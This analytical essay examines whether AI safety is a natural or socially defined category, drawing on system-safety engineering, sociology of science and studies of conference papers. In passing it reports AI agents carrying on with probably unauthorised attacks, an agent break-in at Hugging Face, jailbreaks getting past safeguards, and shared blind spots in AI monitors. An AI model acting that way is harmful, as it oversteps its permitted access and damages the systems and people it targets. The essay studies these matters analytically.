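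The weapons case is less clear in practice. H counts only extra harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that information on how to create pathogens is already easy to find online. They think the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the result. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports tests in which all the leading models beat human experts on questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. The same tests found that most models complied with chemistry requests even when the wording alone revealed a harmful purpose. A patient attacker can also split the instructions into ordinary biology questions, each of which is more like the email.

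### Accidents in which every part works

Systems can also cause harm when no one intends it. Engineers who study such accidents, in a discipline called system safety, reached a similar conclusion. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, one of the discipline's pioneers, to AI. The first is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A lift that breaks down every week is unreliable, but it is safe if it always stops level with a floor and opens its doors. A train door that opens every time the driver presses a button is reliable, but it is dangerous if the button works at full speed.

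Leveson defines a hazard more narrowly than ISO/IEC do, as a system state that will lead to an accident in the worst surrounding conditions. Designers can then write a constraint that keeps the system out of that state, such as "the doors cannot open while the train is moving". Such a constraint resembles a safety property in computer science, but people can enforce it with a mechanical lock, a company rule or a regulator's inspection as well as with software. In Leveson's account, accidents happen when nothing enforces a constraint the system needed.

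Dobbe's example is a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was using its "Autopilot" feature when a lorry drove across the highway in front of it. The car did not brake, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing lorry, and that it could not do so. It also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The automation worked as designed, but nothing in the car prevented the driver from relying on it for more than it was built to do. Testing the vision software alone could have shown that it missed crossing lorries, but not how far drivers would trust it.

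Leveson's method for finding such gaps is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people, programs or institutions, and marks how each can act on the others and what feedback it gets. The analyst then looks for ways the system could lead to a hazard. Each controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and an accurate enough model of what it controls. Dobbe finds all four inadequate in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. One fault was that the system held no information about how a false accusation affects a family. Many of the families went into debt and had to sell their homes or cars.

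A safe record in one setting may also be weak evidence of safety in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy). When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of safety. The MAX 8 version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. After a series of fatal accidents, regulators grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

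The Boeing case only partly supports the system view, because the subsystem differed between the two aircraft, and a closer inspection of the subsystem alone might have revealed the problem. But a company that treats a good benchmark score as proof that a model is safe everywhere makes the same inference Boeing did.

STAMP has weaknesses too. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, an analysis is valid only inside the boundary the analyst draws, and the more detailed it is, the more easily people wrongly assume that a system that passes is safe. Researchers also disagree about whether extra controls prevent accidents or cause new ones by making the system more complicated. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who thinks controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system, but that it is better still to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise.

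### Carrying the idea over to AI

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn system safety into a plan for testing. They divide evaluation into layers, and illustrate them with misinformation:

- Capability: how likely is the system to produce false statements?
- Human interaction: do those statements mislead people, given who is using the system and how clearly the application labels what it generates?
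- Systemic impact: do public knowledge and trust in the media suffer, given a society's habits of sharing information and its fact-checkers?

"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" calls capability tests "critical, but insufficient". A model that invents one date in 20 would be a nuisance in an app for novelists, but might keep people from voting if an election office used it to answer voters' questions. A capability test would give the same result for both. Effects on users and society are harder to study than capabilities. A developer can test factual accuracy before release, but a decline in trust in the media would take years to appear and would have many other possible causes.

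In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for concentrating on technical remedies even though it recognises the need for system safety. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He made a similar charge in AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which bases the charge on the "curse of flexibility", meaning that when software can do almost anything, nobody understands what it should and should not do, so nobody can properly approve it.

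Dobbe also calls the most advanced models "unsafe-by-design", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. If safety exists only at the level of a system in its setting, a model by itself can be neither safe nor unsafe. His claim is easier to defend if he means that nobody could gather enough evidence to declare such a model safe for every possible use.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) are more conciliatory in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety is their term for traditional engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies, because it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. In upstream safety,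 AI developers test a general model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or evading human control, before anyone knows all its uses.

McDermid and colleagues doubt that upstream tests measure risk. Google DeepMind's framework treats a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself as a warning sign. They think nobody can assess the risk or benefit of this ability without knowing the application, because a model might use it to cause serious harm, search for biological signs of cancer or make pictures of cats. They also point out that downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas attempts to bypass a model's safeguards can succeed tens of times in a hundred. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

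Yet McDermid and colleagues do not want engineers to start from scratch with every application. Upstream researchers know, for example, that models often do worse on inputs unlike their training data. An engineer who adapts a driving model from France to Germany can use this to ask specific questions, such as whether any road signs differ and whether the car can recognise them from far enough away. They propose a safety case with separate, connected arguments about the general model, the model adapted to one purpose, the system that contains it and the ethics of using that system at all.

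### When the model acts for itself

*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, describes an app that can give only two answers, "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". Even if the model inside were superintelligent, the app could still only classify food, because an engineer limited its outputs. Restricting an agent to a few harmless outputs would remove most of its usefulness, which comes largely from running commands and sending messages that nobody listed in advance.

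Agents also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise. A chatbot may see only what its user types, but an agent can read files, logs and web pages, and may learn what its actions will affect. Some agents in the 2026 incidents recognised that a target was real, or that an attack was probably unauthorised, and carried on. They had the relevant context, so the fault lay in how they used it. The premise still holds for much deliberate misuse, because a user can give an agent a false story that it cannot check.

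Thousands of organisations may run the same model, which can cause what McDermid and colleagues call common-mode failures, where systems fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a firm has two monitors watching its agent, each of which misses one attack in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if both monitors are copies of the same model, they may miss the same attacks, and as many as one in 100 could get past both. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two different models probably share limitations if their developers trained them on the same data.

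More of the risk therefore goes with the model when it is an agent, because it keeps a tendency learned in training wherever people install it. A good set-up can make the tendency appear less often, but the number of runs also matters. If a set-up cut attacks from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs a day would still produce 100 attacks a day. The effects of those attacks depend on the setting. An agent that looks for passwords does little harm on a machine that holds none, as long as it cannot leave the machine.

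Kroll and colleagues (2026) maintain that their argument covers even large general-purpose models. They think such a model's appearance as a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions that went into it. That is true of how people make the model, but it does not show that the finished model behaves differently in each place. *Position* (2026) takes the opposing side, arguing that developers should impose hard limits on what models can do, even when someone tries to get round those limits. It treats this as a separate goal from alignment, which often depends on context and on people's preferences. Developers would apply the limits by controlling the training data, altering the model's internal workings and placing guardrails on its inputs, outputs and actions. The paper recommends combining these methods because each fails in its own way. The guardrails sit outside the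 model, so even this proposal doesn't rely on the model alone.

### What the system view concedes

Kroll and colleagues accept the technical view that responsible design requires measurable model properties such as robustness, although these properties do not establish safety. The model's properties matter more if someone steals it, because the thief chooses where to use it and the developer's monitoring and access checks no longer apply. Any remaining protection must come from the model itself or from defences that other people maintain, such as email scanners.

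The system view also partly supports the claim that safety is socially defined, because somebody has to decide where the system ends and which outcomes count as losses. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that a system is safe once its risk falls below a tolerable level, and say that the goal should be to eliminate losses altogether. Under this approach, people no longer have to judge how much risk to accept, but they still make a value judgement when they decide what counts as a loss. Kroll and colleagues want that decision to be open to democratic discussion.

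Their title comes from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the American car industry. The industry's safety slogan was "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". "Engineering" meant road design, and the other two words referred to drivers' behaviour, so the slogan covered nothing that the carmakers controlled. Nader included the car within the boundary of the safety problem, and counted the "second collision", in which the people inside are thrown against the vehicle, as a failure of its design. Those injuries were already happening, but an investigator who accepted the industry's boundary had no reason to look for their cause in the car.

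## The case that AI safety is a socially defined category

Some sociologists and critics of the AI industry argue that a fairly small group of researchers, donors and companies decided which dangers the term "AI safety" covers, much as carmakers before Nader kept the design of the car out of discussions of road safety. In their account, the group's main worries came from its history, its donors paid for work on them, and its methods suited some kinds of harm better than others. Harms that did not fit became questions of "ethics" or "fairness", however many people they hurt.

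If AI safety is a socially defined category, an outsider could guess which harms are labelled "AI safety" much better from who does the research and how they do it than from how severe each harm is. This could be true even if everyone involved acted in good faith and all the dangers are real.

### How communities draw boundaries

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for how a community decides who and what belongs to its field. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he stressed that it was useful and rested on observation, but when he compared it with engineering, he stressed that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake. Both descriptions were true of some science, and Gieryn argued that Tyndall chose between them according to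 whom he was competing with for money and authority.

AI safety has boundaries too. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that the obvious definition of the field, research that aims to reduce harm from AI, fits poorly with how its researchers and organisations talk. Some boundaries are written down. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, must first earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment for a living. One way to earn it is to post good work on LessWrong, a larger forum in the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason more accurately about subjects such as AI.

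The other idea that critics borrow is Karin Knorr Cetina's "epistemic culture" (1999), which means the instruments, training, standards of evidence and other arrangements a field uses to produce and check its knowledge. She compared particle physicists, who spent years studying the errors and limits of their own detectors, with molecular biologists. When a biologist's experiment failed, the usual response was to vary the procedure until it worked, without finding out what had gone wrong. Both groups made discoveries, but they had different ideas of what a careful scientist does. If AI safety researchers trust benchmark scores and are wary of interviews, they will more readily recognise a harm that lowers a score than one that people have to describe.

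### How the field grew

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors applied Knorr Cetina's idea to AI safety in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). They asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices keep the field going, and studied four of them:

- Online community-building: career advisers and web forums bring students into the field and introduce them to its ideas.
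- Forecasting: members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and what it might do.
- Research papers: members turn their moral concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions: funders offer money for work on questions they have chosen.

Ahmed and her co-authors argue that these practices reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading forum posts about making those models safer. The community's members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas reach public debate through several channels. Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that people need to understand this culture before they can evaluate its claims. Ahmed later began an interview study and was due to discuss its early findings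 in a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025).

The prizes show how a funder can be open-minded and still set the boundary. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put a great deal of money into the field through the FTX Future Fund. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and whether it would end in disaster. An essay could win by showing that the danger was much smaller than the fund believed, and a community that only wanted to protect its beliefs probably wouldn't have paid for that. But there was no prize for arguing that the important danger was wrongful arrest. FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, though Ahmed and her co-authors found that the community was still thriving.

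The research did not cover other communities in depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. AI ethics also has conferences, funders and shared reading.

A Transformer article reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and the article's publication. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. A small circle of donors pays for much of the field's training, and many of its researchers, funders and company employees are friends, partners or former colleagues. Most people who spoke to the reporter thought they handled these ties in good faith. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter, describes philanthropy in this field as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues.

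Close ties can also affect how researchers read their results. Transformer cites critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compare this research with studies from 50 years ago of apes' use of language, and warn that worried researchers may over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

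However, funding does not fully determine what the field studies. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that grants and publications in the field rarely rise together. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Grants may understate what was spent, because AI companies employ interpretability researchers on ordinary salaries. The paper also finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the view that the field depends on a few donors is partly out of date.

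In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked "AI safety on whose terms?" in an editorial in *Science*. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They thought the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and future dangers. They objected to letting one group set the priorities for everyone, though they did not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI.

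Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, made the broader accusation that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what computer scientists can publish in mainstream venues, as Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

### Sixty-nine thousand abstracts

These arguments rely mostly on history and example. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) tried to measure the boundary of AI safety. They started from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he stood for all humanity. They suspected that AI safety does the same, so that harm to this kind of person counts as catastrophe and harm to Black people counts as bias. They made three predictions and stated in advance what result would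 contradict each one.

The study covered main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, with 69,290 usable abstracts. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or other. A related model then examined the 8,374 safety and ethics candidates more closely and kept those in which that concern was a main aim, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

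Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025. The two kinds of paper differ greatly in what they mention and what evidence they use:

| Feature | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
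| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Includes an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them just as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focus on race. More than half of those appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers.

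Silva and Oduro's most telling examples are harms caused by safety measures. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models better behaved, harm speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter catches 95% of abusive messages, but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 10% of those in African American English. An engineer who measures only the abuse it catches will report a 95% success rate. A safety product has harmed the people whose harmless messages it blocks, yet the researchers who documented such harms described them as ethics problems. Of the 254 papers on race, Silva and Oduro found only three that described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

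Some of their other figures are weaker than they look. They instructed the model to classify social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They admit that research on race therefore counts as ethics partly by construction, and say they rely on measures that do not depend on the classification. But one of those measures, the number of safety papers that mention race, does depend on it, because the model had already classified most papers about racial bias as ethics.

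The gap between 11.3% and 77.8% has a similar problem. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as research on harm to people and groups, so it is unsurprising that most ethics abstracts mention such harm. They also told the model that catastrophic risk alone did not count. An abstract about preventing an AI system from helping to build a weapon that could kill a million people might therefore count as mentioning no harm to people. The figure shows that safety papers seldom discuss the social harms that ethics researchers study, but it doesn't show that safety researchers are indifferent to people.

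The study covers only abstracts from ten conferences, so it misses anything that researchers discussed only in the body of a paper, as well as workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main aim, but much of that agreement could have come from chance. After allowing for chance, the two models agreed much more on whether a paper named Black communities. One author reviewed 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the study's original label in 96.

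Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one in companies' safety frameworks, so they excluded much work on robustness. These problems affect the figures on vocabulary and evidence least, and those figures support the prediction that the label is associated with certain communities and methods.

### Where the catastrophes are missing

Silva and Oduro's own count suggests that catastrophe does not define AI safety, at least in conference papers, although critics often describe the field that way. They found 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (keeping an untrustworthy model from doing damage) and one on biological risk. These 28 papers make up 1.3% of the safety total. Interpretability, red teaming and training models to behave as intended account for 72%.

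A paper's topic may not reveal why somebody wrote it. A biochemist who studies a protein found in tumours may never mention death, even though the work is meant to prevent deaths. Interpretability researchers may likewise hope that their tools will one day expose a model that hides its aims. Work on catastrophic risk may also appear on forums or preprint servers, which Silva and Oduro did not count. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers far too slow for advanced AI. Researchers who share his view often publish on forums or preprint servers instead.

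Even so, catastrophe could dominate the field's public arguments while most of its conference papers have little to do with it. Biological weapons appear in the safety papers almost as rarely as race does. This complicates Silva and Oduro's conclusion that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake", because if that were the whole explanation, harms that threaten everyone should fill those papers.

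The line may depend more on research methods. A researcher can test a thousand jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on a computer in an afternoon, but cannot test a pandemic or years of discrimination that way. Similarly, nearly half of the ethics papers at two of the largest machine-learning conferences concern privacy, which computer scientists have defined mathematically, while few concern governance or public participation.

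Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, and interviewed 17, for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Technical researchers valued studies of people less than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated less with other disciplines. Cost was a common obstacle. One interviewee estimated that computational papers cost less than $1,000 each, while another had to abandon a study of people that would have cost $300,000. A PhD student admitted to including social questions in research made to look like ordinary AI work, because a supervisor cared only about benchmarks.

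Yet when Bo and colleagues asked participants from different disciplines to rate four risks, they broadly agreed about severity, placing biased decisions and human extinction among the more serious. Most participants came through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so they probably agree more than others in their fields do. But if people with similar worries still do different research, their training and budgets must explain part of the difference.

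This is still a social explanation. It fits Knorr Cetina's account of how fields make knowledge better than it fits the claim that safety researchers value some people's lives less. The reason may make little difference to someone whose harm nobody measures.

### Safety authors and ethics authors

If AI safety and AI ethics are separate communities, their members should seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They selected the papers with a list of keywords and a language model, then classified each author by the proportion of safety and ethics keywords in their papers. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were between authors in the same group.

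The separate figures were 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Both can be lower than the overall figure because a link between the camps counts once in the overall figure but counts against both camps in the separate ones. For every 100 links between two safety authors, the percentages imply about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the camps. That puts 177 of all 213 links (83.1%) within a camp, compared with 100 of the 136 links that involve a safety author (73.5%).

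This leaves no room for links to a third group, although 51% of authors in the network used both kinds of keyword. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded these authors from the calculation or assigned each to one side, so 83.1% probably overstates the division.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration arises because some people have far more co-authors than others. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps were within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

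A gap like this can arise without boundary work. Heart surgeons mostly write papers with other heart surgeons, but that doesn't mean they are excluding dermatologists. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition, so it is unclear whether the gap they found is unusually wide. Because safety and ethics share many interests, they suspect that the gap has social causes. For example, ethics researchers want people to understand automated decisions, and safety researchers want to understand the models that make them.

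Ethics researchers also complain that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while safety researchers complain that demands for "justice" are too vague for an engineer to carry out. Silva and Oduro's data give mixed evidence on whether safety draws attention away from ethics. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025 and their share of the total stayed similar, but their share at the machine-learning and language conferences fell. Nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if safety research had not grown.

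The two teams also disagree about what counts as a safety paper, though both set out to measure the same field at many of the same conferences. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, and their own model had put only 27.3% of them in that class. By comparison, it agreed on 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as ethics. The model classified 31.0% of the safety papers as research on reliability, such as robustness and uncertainty, which Roytburg and Miller had included in safety. It classified another 32.1% as general machine learning that used safety vocabulary in a different sense, and 9.6% as ethics.

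### What a field's origins can prove

The most hostile history of AI safety comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper they coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to transforming humanity or spreading it into space. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these overlapping movements to early twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movements inherited its ideas about intelligence, and that the promise of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse come from the same source. Silva and Oduro accept this history and use it to explain why the field overlooks racism.

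Even if the history is right, it does not refute what safety researchers say now. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced correlation into statistics, but his link to eugenics does not make correlations less accurate. The acronym also groups together people with opposite aims, including some who are racing to build superintelligence and others who want governments to ban it. Membership in one of the seven movements therefore reveals little about what someone thinks should be done.

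Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. They say that engineers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can develop adequate safety procedures for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is close to Dobbe's point about the curse of flexibility. The history may still help critics identify assumptions that researchers might have inherited, such as the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase without limit. Critics can then examine those assumptions directly.

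Selective attention to a hazard also does not show that the hazard is invented. During the Cold War, the American government paid for a worldwide network of seismographs to detect nuclear tests. What seismologists could measure depended on military interest, but their instruments recorded real earthquakes and helped confirm that the continents move. Likewise, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was real, regardless of what the investigators at METR had read as students.

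A sociologist can reply that most claims about catastrophe aren't yet supported by an actual intrusion. Outsiders have to rely partly on specialists' judgement about future dangers, so it matters how the specialists came to agree. Suppose an outsider thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, then learns that specialists agree it is likely. If specialists would reach that agreement in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 30% of cases where it isn't, the outsider should raise the estimate to 25%. But if friendship, funding and shared reading would produce the same agreement in 80% of cases where the danger isn't real, the estimate should rise only to about 11%.

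These numbers are invented, but they show how much an argument from origins can achieve. It can make the specialists' agreement nearly worthless as evidence, but it cannot push the estimate below the outsider's initial 10%, because it gives no evidence that the danger is unreal. To lower the estimate further, a critic would have to examine the danger itself.

Independent checks would make agreement more informative, but safety researchers may have few of them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. He coded the papers alone, and ten are too few to describe the field. The result is compatible with up to about 28% of alignment papers citing such a check, though he argues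 that even this rate would make the checks uncommon.

Defenders of the field's priorities can also say that the field ranks dangers by size. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers machines more intelligent than people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He may be right, and everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction. But his ranking depends on how likely he thinks extinction is and how he weighs a possible future loss against harm already happening. Ahmed and her co-authors observe that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

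The sociologists' more practical answer is that the facts people have depend on what they pay attention to. Hugging Face had staff who watched its servers and could report a break-in to the police. When a filter blocks someone's harmless message, that person may never find out, let alone learn that it happens more often to people who speak as they do. This harm is as real as the break-in, but it is recorded only if a researcher thinks to compare the filter's mistakes across dialects.

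## Proposals to widen or narrow the category

If researchers, donors and companies drew the boundary of AI safety, other people can accept this and still argue that they drew it badly and propose to move it. Officials could draw a school's catchment area in many ways, for example, but there are reasons to prefer a boundary that gives most children a short walk over one that sends them across a motorway.

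How broadly AI safety is defined can affect how much support surveys find for it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The later survey defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Researchers may have become more concerned, but the paper acknowledges that the surveys' different definitions may explain the gap.

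### Research that aims to reduce harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a wide definition, the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if and only if the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. The field then includes tests for racial bias in hiring software, research on harm to the workers who prepare a model's training data, and studies of whether a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown.

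Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, even though they often talk as if they held a narrower one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this mismatch using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. The "manifest" concept is the one people believe they are applying, and the "operative" concept is the one that explains what they do. For example, a landlord may say he accepts any reliable tenant but turn away everyone under 30. His manifest concept of a good tenant is about reliability, while his operative concept is partly about age.

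Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two narrower concepts in use. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. Their evidence includes the AI Alignment Forum's statement that it exists foremost because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. They read Weidinger and colleagues' sociotechnical proposal this way. Taken strictly, the Engineering Conception would exclude the instrumental convergence argument and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them.

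To choose between the three, Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering, which asks what it would be best for a word to mean, given what people need it for. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they redefined "planet" and Pluto stopped being one, although nothing had happened to Pluto. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set two tests for a concept of AI safety:

- It should explain what unites the research that everyone already counts as AI safety.
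- It should help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

They argue that the Safety Conception does better on both. Software that detects unusual inputs has little in common with a philosophical paper on why machines might seek power, except that both aim to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains this connection less well, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models and applies equally to ordinary failures. Language models produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs because their training text contained both. A boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms would put these two failures in different fields.

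To test how well each conception would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. The others exclude some projects before comparing them, so they are likely to prevent less harm. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on a current chatbot, and only one writes an introduction about superintelligence. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research, though both have learned the same thing.

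Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a wider field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would no longer get priority automatically, but would keep it if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not prevent more harm.

This argument makes the second test too easy. A wider definition doesn't give a community the ability to rank projects correctly by the harm they prevent, although a community that could do this would do better than one that ignores some of them. A committee choosing between an audit for bias and a study of scheming has no reliable estimate of how much harm either would prevent, and might favour the one that promises results sooner. People can also compare two fields without merging them. A government can decide whether to spend more on cancer or on road accidents without classing surgeons and road engineers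 as one profession.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more convincing about who gets consulted. A minister who wants advice on AI safety will ask people known as AI safety researchers, and may never hear from someone who studies discrimination. They recommend that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places, that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider projects that do not mention catastrophe.

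### Power, legitimacy and justice

Even the Safety Conception leaves out much research on the ethics of AI. Suppose a city uses an AI system to allocate public housing, and the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. A resident could still ask what gives a software company the authority to make such decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think such questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm.

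Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about justice. If a system wrongly refuses someone a home, that person may want an explanation, compensation and a way to challenge the decision. Research on how to provide these things may do nothing to prevent the next mistake, and its main purpose is to do right by the person already harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that safety research usually assumes that some outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has happened. Work that questions either assumption, for example by asking whether anyone can measure fairness at all, often falls outside the field.

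They don't consider such work less important, and they allow one project to belong to several fields. They also count the private concentration of power among AI safety's subjects. Research on stopping a company from gaining a dangerous amount of control therefore counts as AI safety, while research on what would entitle anyone to that control mostly doesn't. Someone who thinks that living under unaccountable power is itself a harm would include both, so the scope of the Safety Conception depends on what the reader counts as harm.

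### How the engineers' concept spread

Fearnley and Habli trace how the meaning of "safety" has changed and do not recommend a definition. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016. One of his examples is bullying, a word psychologists used in the 1970s for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against someone less powerful. The concept then spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online, and vertically to milder behaviour, including unintentional or one-off acts.

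Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering definition of safety, which concerns harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that the concept has spread horizontally to existential risk and to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring tools or propaganda that weakens democracy. They say it has also spread vertically to less severe harms, from injury and severe psychological damage to anxiety, low mood and compulsive use of social media.

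Ethics researchers' concern with discrimination and other researchers' concern with extinction are both additions to this baseline, since neither was central to what engineers meant by safety. So neither camp can claim that its own concern was the original one and that the other camp's concern displaced or diluted it.

The classification is less convincing for extinction itself, because engineers have always counted death as harm. A machine that killed everyone would be unsafe under the old definition too. But existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which gives Fearnley and Habli a better reason for calling it a new kind of concern. People might all be alive and healthy but no longer able to decide anything important about their future, and a definition based on health, property and the environment doesn't cover that.

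Fearnley and Habli attribute the concept's spread mainly to technology, which has created new kinds of hazard. Older machines did a few fixed things in a few known places, so they could cause only a few kinds of harm. A lift might drop its passengers, whereas an AI system might flatter its users or reject their job applications. Fearnley and Habli add that people also stretch concepts for political reasons.

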